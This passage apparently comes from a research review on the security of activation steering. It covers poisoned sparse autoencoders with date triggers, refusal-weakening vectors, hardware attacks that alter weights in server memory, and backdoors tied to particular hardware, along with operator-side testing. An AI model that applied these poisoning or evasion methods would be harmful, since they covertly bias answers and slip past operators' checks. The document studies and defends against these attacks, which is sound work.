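Without tampering, the line never appeared. The year-dependent version was unreliable at most layers, but at layer 6 of Gemma it worked as intended for both years on 98.6 percent of tasks. An attacker could choose a layer where the trigger works and publish an autoencoder for that layer alone.

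For comparison, Ahlers and colleagues also used LoRA to plant the unconditional behaviour in the models themselves. This succeeded on 94 to 100 percent of tasks, so tampering with one add-on was nearly as effective as altering the model. However, the LoRA method was trained on more examples and tested on different tasks.

The tampering barely changed the results of several standard quality checks. The number of active features stayed the same because the encoder was unchanged. Two tests of whether editing a feature has the intended effect, and only that effect, mostly gave similar scores before and after. Programming ability also suffered little. At the median layer, tampering lowered the share of tasks solved by 1.4 points for Gemma and 0.4 for Qwen, but raised it for Llama. The genuine autoencoder had already cut Llama's share from 67.6 to 20.1 percent, while the tampered one cut it to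 33.8 percent, so someone comparing the two might have preferred the tampered version.

One check, "loss recovered", did show a difference in some cases. It measures how much of the model's ability to predict text survives when the autoencoder's output replaces the original activation. At one Qwen layer it dropped from 76.8 to 60.5 percent, and at two others by 3.7 and 1.1 points. In Gemma and Llama it never changed by more than about half a point. A user would also need the genuine file for comparison to notice the drop.

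Reading a few of the generated programs would have exposed the unconditional attack. The quality checks missed it because they test how well an autoencoder represents activations, not what the model writes while using it. Ahlers and colleagues recommend signing files and comparing the model's answers with and without the autoencoder, including on prompts that differ in details that shouldn't matter, such as the date. They did not test how well these measures work.

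### Harm from random and harmless-looking vectors

Steering can weaken refusals even if no one intends it to. Wang and Shu measured harm by counting refusal phrases, which can overstate the harm when strong steering garbles the text. Treating garbled replies as safe can instead make a very strong vector look harmless.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, used the stricter rule and counted incoherent replies as safe. They steered Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with 1,000 random vectors each and gave them the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard safety test. On average, Llama complied with 17 percent of the requests and Qwen with 10 percent. They also steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire had published. These features had recognisable and mostly innocent meanings, and the model complied with 11 percent of the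 requests on average. The most harmful feature, "brand identity", made the model comply with 49 of the 100 requests. A company might well choose that feature to give its assistant a consistent style.

The steering in these tests was very strong, however. The added vector was 1.5 or 2 times as long as a typical activation at that layer, while the speech-model steering code described earlier uses a factor of 0.3 by default. Vectors made in the usual way and applied at more ordinary strengths had smaller effects. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, where the judge counted incomprehensible replies separately, steering typically changed the success rate of plain harmful requests by less than 15 points. But strength doesn't fully explain the effect. Korznikov and colleagues found that the "brand identity" feature, used with the default settings of Goodfire's service, made the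 model answer two requests it should have refused, one of them for a scam email.

They also found that a feature that broke refusals on one request was only slightly more likely than average to do so on another. They conclude that screening features for danger is impractical because it would take an ever-growing set of harmful requests. That is true of proving a feature safe, but finding a reason to reject one is much easier, since 668 of the 1,000 features produced harmful answers to at least five of the 100 requests.

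### Side effects of steering for a useful purpose

Developers sometimes steer a model to stop it from refusing harmless questions, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. *Steering Externalities* found that such a vector also helps prompt attacks succeed, and that its benefit can be small. Steering reduced refusals of harmless requests from 18 to 1 percent in Gemma, but only from 9 to 6 percent in Llama 2 and from 2 to 0 percent in Llama 3, which rarely refused them even without steering.

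Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, measured the side effects more systematically. They used five methods to make vectors that reduce needless refusals, and included correct refusals of harmful requests among the examples so that the vectors would preserve them. They then tested whether the steered models kept their general abilities and still handled harmful requests safely, both when the requests were plain and when they followed a jailbreak prompt, which is text designed to get around a model's refusals. The table gives each model's original percentage, followed by the range of changes, in percentage points, across the five methods.

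| Model | Answers harmless questions that look harmful | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe on harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 (+4 to +10) | 97 (−10 to +1) | 55 (−30 to −19) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 (+4 to +10) | 88 (−3 to +5) | 60 (−18 to −5) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 (+16 to +32) | 95 (−8 to +1) | 92 (−15 to −8) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 (+9 to +18) | 92 (+4) | 60 (−16 to −10) |

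Most of the vectors would pass a test that used only plain harmful requests, yet every one of them made the jailbreak prompts more effective. Steering caused no statistically significant loss of fluency, general knowledge or mathematical ability, except for one method that severely harmed Qwen's fluency and general knowledge, so damaged text doesn't explain the result. Goyal and Daumé also found that Qwen's activations for a harmful request with a jailbreak prompt in front of it look much like those for a harmless request. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore affects both.

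They found a similar problem with a vector meant to reduce false answers. It made models follow a supplied document more often when the document contradicted what they had learned in training. The steered models still answered well without a document, but irrelevant or misleading text misled them more easily. This is a risk for an assistant that reads web pages, because anyone can write them.

### Vectors taken from a badly trained model

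Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a steering vector can cause the same effect in a model without that fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, ran it and the original on the same 6,000 programming requests, and added the average difference in activations to the original model as a steering vector.

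Harmful replies counted only if they scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence. Steering raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate of such replies from 0 to 23.3 percent on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and from 0 to 35.3 percent on HEx-PHI, another set. Across six models, the steered rates ranged from 11 to 58 percent on StrongREJECT and from 15 to 62 percent on HEx-PHI. No model exceeded 5 percent without steering.

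A vector made in the same way from secure code produced no harmful replies on either set, and almost all the replies were coherent. The harm therefore came from what the vector represented, not just from the disturbance of adding a vector, so Cao and colleagues say steering isn't inherently unsafe.

They also varied the steering strength, using a different set of layers. At a strength of 1, only 0.3 percent of replies were both coherent and harmful. The share peaked at 37.4 percent at a strength of 2.5, then fell to 12.8 percent at 3 and to zero at 5, where only 4 of the 313 replies were coherent. An operator who saw no harmful answers at a strength of 5 might think the vector was safe, even though it would be dangerous at a lower strength.

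Cao and colleagues also report that the steered models were more harmful than the fine-tuned ones, but for Qwen3.5-27B on StrongREJECT the difference is small, at 23.3 against 19.8 percent. A steering setup that appears to be the same scored 33.6 percent elsewhere in the paper, so results may vary between runs by more than that difference. The term "emergent misalignment" may also be too strong. It originally described models that gave disturbing answers to ordinary open-ended questions, whereas both test sets consist of harmful requests. The experiment clearly shows that the vector weakened refusals across many subjects, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would treat an ordinary user.

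### Poisoned or merely unsafe

An unsafe vector is one that has a harmful effect, whatever its maker intended, and a poisoned vector is one where someone put that effect there and hid it. Every working poisoned vector is unsafe, but many unsafe vectors aren't poisoned. For example, the clean lowercase vector for Gemma led to harmful answers on 25 percent of requests before anyone tampered with its texts. Someone could also make an unsafe vector from a fine-tuned model without realising that the training data contained insecure code.

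An operator usually can't tell from the model's answers whether a vector was poisoned or is faulty because of an honest mistake, and should reject it in either case. The cause matters more when choosing checks. A signature from a trusted maker gives some protection against poisoning but none against an honest mistake. An attacker can also run the publicly known tests in advance and adjust the vector until it passes, so those tests are more reliable for catching honest mistakes. If there are signs of poisoning, the operator should also distrust other files from the same source and warn the site that hosts them.

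### What an operator can test before installing

Sometimes an operator doesn't need the shared component. The vectors in the poisoning experiment came from only 20 pairs of texts, which an operator could write in an afternoon. For something as simple as answering in Spanish, an instruction in the prompt may be enough, and anyone can check an instruction by reading it.

If the operator wants the component, the most useful test is to compare the model's answers to harmful requests with and without it. The careful user in the poisoning scenario never tried such requests. The test doesn't have to be large. The weakest poisoned vector got harmful answers to about 20 percent of requests, so 20 requests would have about a 99 percent chance of producing at least one harmful answer. If a vector causes harmful answers only 5 percent of the time, the chance is 64 percent with 20 requests and more than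 99 percent with 100. These figures assume that the test requests resemble those on which the vector fails.

Goyal and Daumé's results show that the test should include jailbreak prompts as well as plain requests. The operator should use the strength and layers planned for the live system, repeat the test after changing either, and count garbled replies separately from refusals. For a steering vector, the operator can also measure its cosine similarity with the refusal direction. For a sparse autoencoder, comparing the file's scores with those of a copy from a trusted source helps.

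Refusal tests won't reveal biased content, and tests that use only harmful requests can make a biased component look like a safety improvement. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made models more resistant to harmful requests, but it also made them refuse many more harmless ones. To check for bias, an operator could compare the model's answers about different groups, political positions and competing brands with and without the component, for example on the ambiguous questions in BBQ.

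None of these tests can rule out a trigger that the operator never tries. An autoencoder that misbehaves only when the prompt mentions 2024 would pass every test whose prompt doesn't mention 2024. Varying dates, names and formatting improves the chance of finding a trigger, but the number of possible triggers is unlimited. The tests also cover only the files the operator examined, and confirming that a running service still uses those files requires attestation of the serving stack.

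## Intruders on the server that runs the model

An operator who has tested every component can still lose control of the machine that runs them. Research on steering attacks usually assumes that an attacker has already gained such control. Hashmi and colleagues, for example, start from a component that the attacker already controls. In October 2026, researchers at the security company Eclypsium reached a running model's memory through the hardware that administrators use to manage servers, and changed the model's answers by altering its stored weights. The same access could also expose activations and logits.

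### Eclypsium's demonstration

Lyngaas (2026) reported the demonstration for CNN on 29 October in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. According to a Taiwanese account by 何 (2026), *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, the researchers remotely changed a model's weights and raised its estimate of the chance that China will invade Taiwan. In a second example, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. The attack took less than a minute, and users saw no sign of it.

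The size of the effect is hard to judge. Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, a Turkish account, calls the rise in the Taiwan estimate significant, but neither Kalaycı nor 何 gives the figure before or after. The two examples show that an intruder can get a wanted answer, but not how often the altered model gave it or whether its other answers got worse. The Taiwan example is more worrying for an analyst, because nobody can check a forecast against the truth when the model makes it.

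The attack goes through one of two small computers inside the server. A baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators restart or repair the server remotely, even when its main operating system isn't running. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor, which moves data in and out so that the main processor doesn't have to. According to Kalaycı, the attacker needs access to the BMC or the DPU, specific technical knowledge, and a server with the relevant protections off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change the code and data in the server's memory.

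Operators can compare a weights file with a trusted copy before loading it, but this common precaution does not detect later changes to the weights in memory. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's report on the resulting "integrity gap" between the file that passed the check and the state that produces the answers. Reloading the model from the clean file would undo the changes, unless the intruder still had access and repeated them.

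### Nvidia's reply and the interests involved

Eclypsium ran its demonstration on an Nvidia computing platform, but says other companies' hardware is open to similar attacks. According to 何, an Nvidia spokesperson replied that the industry already knows of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. Eclypsium's answer, reported by Kalaycı, is that a protection is only as effective as its configuration and use. Both statements can be true. The practical risk depends on how many operators leave the protections off, which a demonstration on a specially prepared machine can't show.

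Both companies have something to sell. In June 2025, Eclypsium announced a product that monitors the integrity of hardware and firmware in AI data centres (Eclypsium, 2025), and in December it joined Nvidia's programme for start-ups. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents the demonstration as joint work with Nvidia. Nvidia used its reply to point to a new security platform, probably the one covered in ABC News' *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026).

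These interests are more a reason to be cautious about how common the danger is than to doubt that the attack works. Nvidia had little to gain from helping to fake an attack on its own product. Two independent hardware-security experts reviewed the findings for CNN, and both found them credible and worth taking seriously. Eclypsium has briefed the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

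### How an outsider might get that far

Operators usually keep BMCs on a separate network, so an outsider would first need a stolen password, a software flaw or a foothold elsewhere in the data centre. But Moore (2026) argues in *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, that the controllers themselves are still badly insecure. A single login to a BMC gives access to the server's keyboard and screen, its power switch, its firmware updates and the disk it starts from.

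An intruder might also get to the server before the victim does. In 2019 Eclypsium described an attack called Cloudborne, which plants code in the BMC of a rented server. The code remains when the next customer takes over the machine, even if the operating system is reinstalled.

Attackers may not need to go through management hardware. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, describes the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. An incident from August 2026 supports this. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), researchers used a flaw in Nvidia's NemoClaw software to reach Ollama, a program that runs open models, and make a lasting change to a model's behaviour. Nvidia has since fixed the flaw. Software bugs like this are far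 more common than routes through management hardware, and more attackers know how to use them.

A cruder attack is to cause faults in GPU memory. GPUHammer, a 2025 attack, only requires the attacker to run a program on the same GPU as the model, which can happen when a cloud provider divides one GPU among several customers. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80 to 0.1 percent by flipping a single bit. The models in that study sorted images into 1,000 categories, so random guessing would also be right 0.1 percent of the time.

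Flipping one bit can ruin a model because a flip in the part of a number that stores its scale can make a weight tens of thousands of times larger. In a language model, this damage would probably produce invalid output rather than biased answers, and users would notice at once. To slant answers about Taiwan, an attacker would have to change a particular set of weights and leave the rest alone, which is much harder when faults can flip only certain bits. Error-correcting memory, available on many data-centre GPUs, also repairs single flipped bits.

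Any of these routes may reach only part of a large service. If a provider runs 1,000 copies of a model and an intruder controls the server behind one of them, about one request in a thousand goes through the altered copy. The intruder can't easily choose whose requests those are. A hospital or ministry that runs its own copy on a single server is more exposed, since every question from its staff goes to that server.

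### From weights to activations and logits

An intruder who can write directly to memory would find weights easier to target than activations, because weights stay in place for as long as the model is loaded, while an activation lasts only a moment. A model with 80 layers that produces 50 tokens a second spends an average of a quarter of a millisecond on each layer. The intruder would have to find and overwrite the right activations within that time, then do it again for every token.

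An easier way is to change the instructions that run the layers and pick the next token, which also sit in memory. Kalaycı reports that the DPU gives access to code as well as data. An intruder who changed that code once could add a vector or edit the logits at every step from then on. This is an inference from the kind of access Eclypsium demonstrated. Neither the Taiwan example nor the chest-pain example involved such a change, and rewriting a working program without crashing it takes more skill than overwriting numbers. An intruder who took over the host's operating system could more easily add a forward hook or a logit plug-in, as the operator would.

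A change to the weights can also do the work of a steering vector. In GPT-2 and some other models, each part of a layer finishes by adding a learned constant to its output:

output = W·h + b

Here W is a table of weights, h is the input to this last step and b is the constant. Replacing b with b + c·v has exactly the same effect as adding c·v to the residual stream at every position. In GPT-2 XL, b has 1,600 entries, about one millionth of the model's weights. Llama models have no such constants, but Yin and colleagues showed that an attacker can build a steering effect into ordinary weight tables.

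Eclypsium's demonstration therefore shows that an intruder can reach the memory where a permanent, unconditional steering effect could be stored. It is weaker evidence for an edit that changes from one user or question to the next, because that kind of edit needs code.

### Small changes that grow

In *Steering in the Shadows* (November 2025), Xu and colleagues assume that an attacker already has white-box access to a model, or can tamper with it in the supply chain before someone else deploys it. They ask how little the attacker would then have to change. They argue that operators check training data, prompts and refusals but treat the forward pass, the calculation that turns input into logits, as a technical detail.

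Xu and colleagues' method relies on the known tendency of language models to concentrate attention on the first token, a marker that opens every text and carries no information about the subject, so later positions keep drawing on the same place. They identify a region of the residual stream where a small change in the right direction has an unusually large effect on what follows. In what they call causal amplification, each altered token then influences the next, and the text moves further from what it would have been.

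If each new token enlarged the effect by 5 percent, for example, the effect would be about 11 times as large after 50 tokens. Real growth is less regular, and it has to level off once the text fully shows the intended trait. But because the effect compounds, a push near the start of an answer can matter more than the same push near the end.

The attack, Sensitivity-Scaled Steering, changes the model's activations at the first token and makes further changes during generation. It limits the total change and applies most of it to the layers and tokens to which the output is most sensitive. On several open-weight models, it produced large shifts in four traits (malice, hallucination, flattery and sentiment), while the text stayed coherent and the models kept their general abilities.

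This weakens the objection that a steering vector strong enough to be useful in an attack will visibly damage the text, but the objection may still hold for narrower aims. The four traits are broad, and a model can show flattery or a gloomy tone in almost any sentence. A single false claim about one country or product fits in fewer sentences, and Xu and colleagues did not test that kind of target.

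The limit on the size of the change also constrains an intruder less than an experimenter. Someone who controls the server can add a vector of any size, and would keep it small only to preserve the quality of the text or to evade software that detects unusual activations.

### Simpler things an intruder could do

An intruder with this much access has more direct ways to change the answers. They could add a sentence to the hidden system prompt, rewrite replies after the model finishes them, or send some requests to a different model. These methods are also more precise. An intruder can instruct the model to treat a specific claim as likely, such as an invasion of Taiwan, whereas Hashmi and colleagues' controller failed for three of the six groups they tried to favour.

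Camargo compares the places where an attacker can alter an answer. Activation and logit edits put no text in the prompt, leave the weights unchanged, and can apply to only some requests. The table compares them with the alternatives on those three points.

| What the intruder does | Adds text to the model's input | Fails a check of the weights file | Can single out users or topics |
|---|---|---|---|
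| Edits the hidden prompt | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rewrites the reply | No | No | Yes |
| Swaps the model | No | Only if the file changes | Yes |
| Changes weights in memory | No | No | Only with a built-in trigger |
| Steers activations or edits logits | No | No | Yes |

Rewriting the reply does as well as steering on all three points. Changing the weights in memory also gets past a check of the file, as Eclypsium showed. An attack can also be selective without live interference. According to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026), the security company CertiK built a backdoor into a model's weights that makes an AI agent call tools only on particular hardware. Someone who tested the same file on a different machine could see nothing wrong. That backdoor targets particular machines rather than people, but the year-dependent autoencoder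 of Ahlers and colleagues shows that a stored component can also respond to a prompt's content.

Steering has advantages over rewriting that the table leaves out. Most chat services display text as the model produces it, so a program that rewrites whole replies has to hold them back, and users would notice the delay. A fluent rewrite also usually needs a second language model, which takes memory and computing time. A steering vector for Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries and fits in 8 kilobytes. Adding it at one layer takes 4,096 additions per token, compared with roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations to run the model.

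Rewriting can also create contradictions. If the operator logs the model's output and a user saves the text they received, the two copies will differ. A reasoning model's written reasoning may favor one product while the altered answer recommends another. If the user then asks why, the model will explain its original recommendation, unless the intruder has also altered the stored conversation. Steering avoids these problems because the model itself produces the biased text and continues from it.

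Steering has a narrower advantage over editing the prompt. A hidden instruction of 280 characters adds about 70 tokens to every request. The operator may notice it in records of prompts or token counts, and it may leak to users. But the intruder can write the instruction in a minute, without collecting examples or choosing a layer and steering strength, and it will probably keep working when the operator installs a new model. A steering vector fits only the model it came from, so the intruder would have to make and tune another after each update, which may be every few weeks at the leading companies.

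### When an intruder would choose steering

Activation steering leaves no text behind, but it needs something to apply the steering vector, such as a forward hook, a plug-in or a changed instruction in memory. An operator could find such a change by comparing the running software with a trusted copy. Steering is therefore hard to detect only for operators who inspect prompts, replies and weights but not the code that runs the model. Attestation, by which a machine proves what software it is running, is one attempt to let operators verify that code.

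Steering makes most sense for an intruder who expects to stay for months and wants a slight, consistent slant, such as a foreign intelligence service that wants a ministry's assistant to overstate the risk of war. 何 reports a warning from Eclypsium that states such as China, Russia and the United States could target particular users in this way. Such an attacker has the time and resources to tune a vector, would lose a great deal if an analyst found a strange sentence in the system prompt, and doesn't need to control any single answer exactly.

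Steering is a poor way to deliver a single decisive falsehood. An intruder who wanted one patient to ignore chest pain would need the model to give the intended answer on the first attempt, and an instruction or a rewritten reply is more dependable than a vector that works on only some questions. Logit edits have the same weakness, except where the whole answer is a yes, a no or a number. Most criminals would also find better uses for the access, since someone who can read a server's memory can copy private conversations or the model's weights and sell them.

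An outsider may be able to change a model's answer without breaking into the server. For example, if an assistant searches the web before estimating the risk of an invasion, a few alarming pages might raise its estimate.

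## Whether a prompt can produce the same behaviour as a steering vector

An attacker who can change an assistant's answer with a web page may not need to edit its activations. Researchers often steer a model to show that its safety training is fragile, and readers may conclude that a user could get the same result with a prompt. Two papers report results that seem to conflict on this point. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that almost surely no prompt produces the same internal states as steering. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) found text that reproduces a vector's effect almost perfectly for one behaviour and partly for another.

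### Why no prompt matches a steered state

The proof starts by comparing the set of possible prompts with the space of possible activations. A model has a fixed vocabulary, so someone could in principle list every prompt, starting with those of one token, then those of two, and so on, which makes the set of prompts countable. Each prompt produces one activation per token position at a given layer, so all prompts together produce only countably many activations. The activation space is continuous, because each entry of an activation can be any real number, so nearly all points in it are activations that no prompt produces.

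A steering vector could still happen to move the model from one of these points exactly onto another. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues take a steered prompt s and an unsteered prompt s′ and consider the squared distance between their activations:

g(Θ) = ‖r̃(s; Θ) − r(s′; Θ)‖²

Here Θ is all the model's weights, r̃ is the activation with the vector added, and r is the activation without it. The two prompts match only if g is zero.

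The function g is real-analytic in the weights, which means that a power series describes it exactly around every point. A transformer has this property if its feed-forward parts use smooth functions, and a steering vector made by averaging has it too, because it's a sum of the model's own activations. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, x² − 1 is zero at only two points. Finding one setting of the weights where g isn't zero therefore rules out the first case. Mishra and colleagues construct such settings by hand, mostly by switching off nearly all of the network. For any given pair of prompts, the chance that randomly drawn initial weights produce a match is therefore zero. The chance that any pair matches is also zero, because the number of pairs is countable and countably many zero probabilities add up to zero. Earlier work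 by Nikolaou and colleagues showed that ordinary training doesn't undo this kind of result.

An attacker could make the steered activations match a prompt's by setting the vector to the exact difference between two prompts' activations. But Mishra and colleagues prove that the match almost surely breaks at the next token.

The proof also assumes that the examples used to make the vector vary in length and that no position has the same token in every example in a set. Chat models violate the second condition as literally stated, because software wraps every prompt in the same opening and closing tokens. The proof can probably be repaired, since whatever both sets share cancels in the subtraction.

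A bigger gap between the proof and real models is that computers round each entry of an activation, which turns the continuous space into a very fine grid. In Llama 3.2 1B, an activation has 2,048 entries, usually of 16 bits each, so it has 2^32,768 possible values. There are more possible prompts of 2,000 tokens, about 2^34,000, so counting alone can't rule out that a prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering. But it gives no reason to expect a match for any particular steered state. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover coarser rounding, known as quantisation, but their tests gave the same result on a 4-bit version of Llama.

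### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues tested three small open models (Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B). They steered the models away from refusing ten harmful requests and toward an "evil" persona on ten other questions. They then tried to recover a prompt from the activations with SipIt, an existing algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that matches and moves to the next position. SipIt recovered the prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

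When the researchers accepted the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it would without steering. The vector had moved the model's state a short way from the one the original prompt produces, but not toward the state of any other prompt.

SipIt only looks for prompts of the same length as the original. To try longer ones, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often complied, as the steered model did, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. In another test, a model told to copy a steered reply did so word for word, again with different activations. No search of this kind can cover all possible prompts, so the general claim depends on the proof. The tests are better evidence that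 a model can give similar or even identical text from very different internal states, which the proof leaves open.

### Text that imitates a vector

Akar's search had an easier target. The aim was to find a suffix, usually 20 tokens long, that brought the activations at four layers as close as possible to the steered ones, but only at the few formatting tokens between the user's prompt and the reply. Akar also added the steering vector only at those tokens, whereas Mishra and colleagues added theirs at every position, including those in the reply.

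The table shows results for two of the models, in percent. The German test used 30 prompts and the refusal test 22. A "shared" suffix is one that Akar made for a whole group of prompts and then tried on new ones.

| Model and method | Answers in German | Avoids refusal phrases | Gives a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, steering vector | 90.0 | 81.8 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, suffix for each prompt | 86.7 | 90.9 | 27.3 |
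| Gemma 2 2B, shared suffix | 73.3 | 63.6 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, suffix for each prompt | 96.7 | 90.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, shared suffix | 80.0 | 100.0 | 59.1 |

For German, prompt text recovered nearly all of the vector's effect. When Akar made a separate Gemma suffix for each prompt, the suffixes suppressed the usual refusal phrases at least as well as the vector did, but a classifier judged far fewer of the replies harmful. The vector produced harmful answers to only half the requests, which limited what any imitation could achieve. Without a suffix, the rate of harmful answers was between 4.5 and 13.6 percent across four models, so the effect is real, though with 22 requests each extra success adds 4.5 percentage points.

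The suffixes came about equally close to their target activations for both behaviours, so closeness is a poor predictor of whether the behaviour will follow. Targeting a vector also did not clearly work better than targeting the wanted reply, since the ordinary GCG search, which targets the reply, produced harmful answers to 13.6 percent of requests on Gemma and 50 percent on Qwen.

Shared German suffixes often worked on related models. One made for Qwen3 1.7B got German answers to 95 percent of prompts from Qwen2.5 1.5B, but one made for Gemma 2 2B got them to only 5 percent from the larger Gemma 2 9B. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the Gemma suffix into readable text halfway through the search, the final version got German answers to 100 percent of prompts from the larger model. The words probably explain this more than the vector does, since a readable request for German should work on any model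 that understands it. Suffixes designed to suppress refusal mostly failed to transfer. The shared ones produced harmful answers to at most 9 percent of requests on four of the five other models tested.

Akar also let the search use input vectors that correspond to no real token. At a lower steering strength, this raised the share of Gemma's answers that were in German from 53 to 97 percent. Restricting the search to real text can evidently make imitation much harder, even when it doesn't prevent it.

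### Different states, similar answers

The theorem and the imitation results are compatible because the theorem concerns identical internal states, while Akar measured similar behaviour. Two ordinary prompts, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Name the capital of France", also almost surely produce different activations, yet both get the answer Paris. The model turns a continuous state into one of a limited number of tokens, so a wide range of states leads to the same token.

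Mishra and colleagues sometimes overstate their conclusion. They write in one caption that no real prompt exhibits steered behaviour, but Akar's German results are a counterexample if "behaviour" means the text a user sees.

They are still right, in practice, that success with a steering vector doesn't by itself show that a model has a weakness users can exploit. They compared steering with a simple attack that forces the first word of the reply, using 572 harmful requests. On Llama 3 8B, the share of replies without a refusal phrase rose from 4 percent to 93 percent with the forced word and 99 percent with steering. On a version of the same model trained to withstand disturbed activations, the share stayed at 0 with the forced word but rose to 91 percent with steering. Someone who saw only the steering results would think the two models almost equally weak. The measure only checks for refusal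 phrases, so it overstates how much real help the models gave. Forcing the first word also requires control over the start of the reply, which many chat services don't offer.

The theorem is no reason for operators to feel reassured either, because a prompt with a completely different effect on the activations may produce the same harmful answer. Operators can find out only by testing prompts. A steering vector's failure is also weak evidence of whether a prompt would succeed.

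*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes steering interventions trained to mimic the effect of a prompt. Interventions at a single layer worked clearly better when their strength could vary from one activation to the next. The best versions, which acted at all layers, outperformed the prompt on all three language models in one test and on three of four in another. Tests of a single fixed vector may therefore underestimate what someone with white-box access could do.

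### How well each method produces traits and viewpoints

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting on Llama 3.1 8B across 50 behaviours, a much wider range than Wang and Shu or An and colleagues covered. They used 1,000 test prompts for each behaviour. For the prompting condition, they only told the model who it was. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each reply showed the intended trait, from 0 to 100.

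| Kind of behaviour | Prompt | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misalignment, such as deception or flattery | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Recognisable characters, such as a vegan advocate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Steering did about as well as prompting for general dispositions and much worse where the reply needed particular knowledge. Hallucination was a large exception, with the vector scoring more than 60 points higher than the prompt. That matters for attacks meant to produce false answers, but inventing things freely is different from repeating a falsehood the attacker has chosen, which a prompt can state explicitly.

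Steering had severe side effects. Relevance averaged 44 under steering, against 79 and 82 for two prompted models, and coherence averaged 49, against about 88. These averages cover all the trials, probably including some at strengths too high to be useful, so steering at a tuned strength would do less damage. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) also reports widespread unintended effects across 67 behaviours in three models. These effects are often asymmetric. For example, steering toward one behaviour may strengthen a second, while steering toward the second weakens the first.

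The nearest comparison for political slant concerns moral values. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) gave six open models a questionnaire that measures how much a person cares about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. People on the left and right tend to weigh these differently. Three models answered attentively enough to analyse. Switching the prompt from a persona that valued care and fairness to one that valued loyalty, authority and purity moved their scores by a combined 20 to 33 points out of a possible 60. A steering vector made from one pair of prompts flattened the differences between the five values instead. The prompt clearly worked better, but the vector was the simplest kind, added at one fixed layer, and one built from hundreds of examples might have done more.

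The prompt's effect also depended heavily on the model. Two of the models that failed the attention check moved by less than 2 points, because they gave much the same answers whatever the persona.

### Demographic preference in mortgage decisions

In a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) looked for racial bias using both prompting and steering. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for names associated with Black or White Americans, and asked Gemma 3 12B to approve or deny each one. The model treated the two groups alike, but its activations differed between them, and the researchers used the average difference as a steering vector.

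At the most sensitive layers, the vector reversed nearly all the decisions it was meant to change, but only in one direction. For example, moving applications with White-associated names toward the Black average had a strong effect, while the opposite shift had little. In Qwen2.5 14B, the opposite shift had the stronger effect. An attacker would therefore have to test each model to learn which decisions a vector could change.

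A prompt could also produce bias. Tripathy and Buckmann had a second language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly, and it found wordings that significantly disadvantaged applicants with Black-associated names without openly asking for this. The sizes of the two effects are hard to compare, because the steering result counts reversed decisions and the prompt result concerns a gap between groups. In the steering test, the researchers chose which group's applications to steer, whereas the prompt was the same for everyone and the model distinguished applicants by their names. An attacker who wanted to discriminate by steering would therefore need extra software to recognise the group, or a vector that affects the groups differently.

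### Brand promotion

No published study seems to have promoted the same brand with both a prompt and a steering vector. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests giving each advertiser its own vector, but only as a possible extension.

The closest comparison comes from a study of an advertising product, which used a logit edit instead of a steering vector. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that waits until the model starts to write a sponsored name or phrase on its own, then raises the logits of the tokens that would complete it. The study compared this with putting advertisements in the system prompt and letting the model decide whether to use them. Another model scored the replies out of 90. The table gives results for the general version of AdSteer on Qwen3-8B.

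| Questions and method | Natural | Trustworthy | Advertisement noticed | Invites a click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities, prompt | 52.5 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 78.0 |
| Humanities, logit edit | 75.0 | 81.0 | 87.0 | 84.0 |
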